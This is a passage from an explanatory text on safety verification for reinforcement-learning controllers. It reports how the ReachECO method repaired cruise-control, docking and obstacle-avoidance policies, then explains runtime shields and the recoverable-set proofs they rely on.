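Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs, with priority for actions close to the original ones. The verifier then repeats every step that the new actions could have affected.

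Kresse and colleagues prove that any policy ReachECO returns is safe under the environment model and over the stated horizon. ReachECO also always stops if there are finitely many cells and actions and the solver always finds a joint repair when one exists. If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever there is one that the verifier can confirm with its approximations. Fine-tuning methods such as VESPA aren't guaranteed to find a safe policy.

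ReachECO was tested on cruise control, spacecraft docking, and steering a car around two obstacles. Each policy's failure rate comes from 1,000 sampled episodes.

| Policy | Failures before repair | Part of the policy changed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, five policies | 12 to 33% | 8.2% of states on average | 2,434 → 3,861 |
| Docking, policy 1 | 0% | 5 cells | 3.07 → 3.07 |
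| Docking, policy 2 | 0% | None | 2.99 → 2.99 |
| Docking, policy 3 | 24.1% | 3,309 cells | 3.00 → 3.06 |
| Car with obstacles | 0% | 39 cells | Not reported |

All nine policies ended with a proof. The 3,309 cells are less than 0.001% of that policy's cells. On cruise control, the reward rose because each collision subtracts 2,000 points and the repaired policies have no collisions.

In the cruise-control test, ReachECO received the losing set, which contains the states from which a collision is unavoidable. Retraining on the failures with the same information also produced policies that passed, but it changed the actions nine times as much on average as ReachECO did. ReachECO can also discover losing states as it runs. On a smaller version of the task, discovering them this way cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds, and supplying the exact losing set cut it to 3 seconds.

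Repairing the obstacle-avoiding car's policy took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. The owner gets a proof, but the repair may have included a small unnecessary change, because the sampled episodes almost never reached some of those cells.

The main difficulty is searching many steps back. The larger cruise-control task needed searches at least 11 steps deep. With 11 possible actions at each step, there are 285 billion sequences, so without the losing set, Kresse and colleagues had to restrict the search to full braking. All three tasks have at most four state variables. In principle, the method could also repair decision trees, since each leaf is a box with a fixed action, but these experiments used circuits of lookup tables.

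### Shields

An owner can also leave the policy unchanged and add a *shield*, a program that checks each action while the machine is running and replaces dangerous ones. The policy can then be a neural network too large for any verifier. König and colleagues point out that the proof must then be about the shield, which has to stay in place for as long as the machine is in use.

The central task is to find a set C of recoverable states and prove that

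$$\forall s \in C \;\; \exists a : \; f(s, a) \in C$$

C must contain the whole start set and no unsafe states, and the shield must allow only actions that keep the next state in C. The machine is then never in an unsafe state when a decision is made, whatever the policy proposes. The proof must also cover the motion between decisions, and the shield must find a permitted action before the next decision is due.

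The car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, so a shield that intervenes only when the obstacle is 40 metres away may act too late. If the car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, it travels 2 metres between decisions, so the shield must forbid keeping the same speed at any distance under 42 metres. It must start forbidding acceleration at a somewhat greater distance.

A proof about a shield depends on the same five items as a proof about a policy. A laser scanner that misses a wall would mislead the shield just as it misled the racing policies. A shield could also keep a car safe by never letting it move, and the car would then never reach its goal, so the evaluator has to measure the average return again with the shield on. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields for reinforcement learning mainly on small problems with finitely many states.

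ReachECO's repair resembles a shield built into the policy, since it overrides the original action in a fixed list of cells. But the verifier checks the combined policy before deployment, so the machine does not need to run a separate safety calculation at every step.
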